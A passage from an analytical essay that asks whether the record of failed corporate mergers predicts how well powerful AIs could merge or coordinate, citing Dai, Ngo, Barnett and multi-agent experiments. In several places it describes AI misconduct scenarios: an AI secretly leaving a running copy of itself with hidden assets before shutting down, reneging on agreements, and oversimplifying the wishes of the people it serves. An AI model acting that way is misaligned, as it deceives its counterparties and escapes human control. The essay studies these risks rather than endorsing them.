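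One critic replied that engineers already merge models by combining their parameters, and that two developers could also pool their computing power, algorithms and data to train a new model. Barnett said he meant merging two agents' values, and doubted that combining parameters does this. The critic then asked why the limits of current AIs should be evidence about future ones. That seems a fair question for anyone who expects progress, and even gradual change can end in AIs that act as a single agent.

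Barnett's view affects how long the record of firms remains useful. If AIs pass slowly through a stage in which they coordinate about as well as people, company mergers may be a reasonable guide to that stage but a poor one to later stages. If AIs skip that stage, the record is a poor guide from the start.

AIs could also be worse than people at keeping agreements. A commenter on Dai's post pointed out that people have bodies, which makes it hard for them to hide from a government, while a program that can copy itself anywhere in the world may be able to renege easily. The commenter also thought AIs might have less in common with one another than people do, because they can have a much wider range of goals and ways of thinking. Dai again answered that designers can search for minds without these problems.

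The worry about copies also applies to joint construction, because an AI could leave a copy of itself running elsewhere before shutting down, with some assets the other AI never knew about. Shareholders who sell a company can't keep a working duplicate of the business, though they can hide a debt.

### Mergers that managers chose

Managers decide which mergers take place, and they mostly choose ones they expect to benefit from, so researchers never see how a random pair of companies would have done. For example, suppose there are 100 possible mergers in each of two industries.

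| | Industry A | Industry B |
|---|---|---|
| Possible mergers that would succeed | 50 | 20 |
| Possible mergers that would fail | 50 | 80 |
| Share that managers judge correctly | 70% | 90% |
| Good mergers they carry out | 35 | 18 |
| Bad mergers they carry out | 15 | 8 |
| Observed failure rate | 30% | 31% |

The observed failure rates are almost the same, but a randomly chosen merger would fail half the time in industry A and four-fifths of the time in industry B. An observed failure rate depends on how well managers choose which mergers to attempt, as well as on how hard it is to merge.

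Firms choose their mergers, but AIs would too, so this selection doesn't by itself make the failure rate among firms too high or too low as an estimate for AIs. If AIs judge partners better than managers do, they could have a lower failure rate even if merging is just as hard for them. They might well judge better, since they could rehearse a merger with copies and wouldn't have a chief executive's bonus as a reason to merge.

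AI systems may have fewer partners to choose from than companies do. A company that wants to expand can look at dozens of targets and buy the one that fits best. A powerful AI that merges to avoid a war has to merge with whoever threatens it, however badly the two fit together. Companies seldom merge this way, so the record includes few mergers like those that Alexander and *AI 2027* describe.

### What the merger replaced

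A merger can disappoint the companies' owners and still be better than not merging. Most companies have a tolerable alternative, since they can continue to compete or trade under laws that protect their property, but the alternative for two AIs may be much worse.

Dai described two countries, A and B, that are considering a war. Both know that A has a 0.9 chance of winning and that the war would cost each of them $1 trillion. They could save the money by rolling a ten-sided die, with A taking over B on nine of the ten numbers. But if nobody can enforce the result, A will attack anyway if it loses the roll. B's chance of being conquered then rises to 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99, so B has no reason to agree to the roll.

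Suppose two AIs own $10 trillion between them, and a war would destroy a fifth of it. A merger that wasted a tenth would still save them $1 trillion compared with fighting. Shareholders who lost a tenth of their combined wealth in a merger would call it a failure, because they could have kept that wealth if their companies had stayed separate. A merger with losses large enough to be a mistake for two companies could therefore still be worthwhile for two AIs that would otherwise fight.

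AIs might do better separate than merged if contracts between them become as cheap as some economists expect. The failure rate of corporate mergers can't settle whether this is likely, because the answer depends on how well AIs would do without merging.

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) makes this kind of comparison directly with AI agents. In its experiments, several people with different goals shared a limited resource. Either one agent acted for everybody, or each person had a separate agent and the agents could message each other. Without further help, the single agent did better in all four settings. For example, when people's jobs competed for a computing budget, separate agents based on Claude Opus 5 achieved 30 per cent of the best possible result, while a single agent achieved 64 per cent.

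Better instructions often removed the single agent's advantage. In a clinic with a full calendar, the agents had to find appointments for urgent patients and rebook the people displaced. Separate Opus 5 agents did both in 70.5 per cent of cases and the single agent in 84.3 per cent. When the separate agents were told to insist on a same-day visit, to act on what they heard from other callers and to book before ending the call, they reached 95.3 per cent. This result shows that a team's poor record is weak evidence for merging until someone has tried to improve the team. It doesn't show that separate agents are better in general, because Paliskara and colleagues compared them with a single agent that had no such instructions.

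Separate agents can also outperform a single agent when they share one large job. In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026), teams of up to sixteen workers did so, but they cost substantially more to run.

None of these experiments involved a merger in Dai's sense. The single agent in *Worse Together* never had a goal of its own to give up, and nobody had to bargain over how much each person's wishes would count.

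### Companies as an easy case

The sceptic could strengthen their argument with Ngo's remark that companies are close to having an explicit goal. A company is supposed to maximise value for its shareholders, and because money measures that value, two companies can combine their goals by adding them together. Ngo thinks this helps companies raise money and buy one another.

He sees something similar in royal marriages such as the one that united Spain. A country's interests are messy and hard to write down, but a royal family's are relatively simple, so a marriage that guaranteed both families power could join two countries without reconciling what their people wanted. In an answer on *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well*, Dai made the related point that AIs with simpler values, such as paperclip maximisers, would have an advantage in coordinating and merging.

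Two boards seldom have trouble adding one profit target to another. Mergers run into trouble afterwards, when employees don't share the combined target or can't work together on it. Because combining the goals is seldom what fails, these failures aren't strong evidence that harder cases would fail more often, even if companies are an unusually easy case.

Failed corporate mergers are good evidence that agreement between owners isn't enough to make a merger work. This applies to AI systems if their merged organisation would still consist of many agents with their own goals. If they would instead be replaced by a successor that pursues one goal throughout, the closer comparison is with the easy part of a corporate merger, the agreement between owners, which usually goes well.

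Companies also avoid the problem of unreadable goals, since a buyer already knows roughly what a seller's shareholders want. Ngo thinks this problem matters more for merging than whether an agent maximises expected utility, but corporate failure rates don't measure it.

Simplifying a goal to make merging easier can leave out interests the goal was meant to serve. The Spanish marriage could suit both royal families whether or not it suited their subjects. An AI that acts for millions of people might likewise find partners more easily if it simplified their wishes, but the merger could then formally succeed while leaving out much of what those people cared about.

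### How much of the failure rate carries over

The failure rate that corporate mergers imply for AIs depends on why those mergers fail. Suppose 60 per cent of corporate mergers fail, and a share s of those failures would still have happened without the causes peculiar to human organisations. If nothing else changes, the implied failure rate for AIs is 0.6 × s.

| Share of failures that carry over (s) | Implied failure rate for AIs |
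|---|---|
| 0.2 | 12% |
| 0.5 | 30% |
| 0.8 | 48% |

These figures, including the 60 per cent, are illustrations rather than estimates, because measured failure rates vary enormously with the definition of failure and no study estimates s. AI mergers would usually work at one end of the table and fail about half the time at the other, so someone who knew the corporate failure rate exactly would still know very little about how often AI mergers would fail.

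Estimating s would be difficult even with good data. Researchers would have to decide whether each failed merger would have failed anyway, and analysts still disagree about a case as famous as DaimlerChrysler. Counting each failure under its main cause would tend to underestimate s. If a company loses its best engineers and also can't afford its pension obligations, an analyst may blame the departures, but the merger might have failed even if everyone had stayed.

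The value of s also varies among AIs. It should be higher for an alliance of separately trained agents, which can lobby and mislead one another much as managers do, than for a single successor with one utility function. Experiments can isolate one cause at a time, as the picture-naming experiment did with mismatched conventions.

AI mergers could also fail because of problems that companies don't have, such as hidden copies and unreadable goals. If these ruined 30 per cent of the AI mergers that would otherwise succeed, the total failure rate with s at 0.2 would rise from 12 per cent to 0.12 + 0.88 × 0.3, or about 38 per cent. With s at 0.8, it would rise from 48 to about 64 per cent. When s is 0.2, most of the failures come from these AI-specific problems, and further research on corporate mergers would not reveal how common they are.
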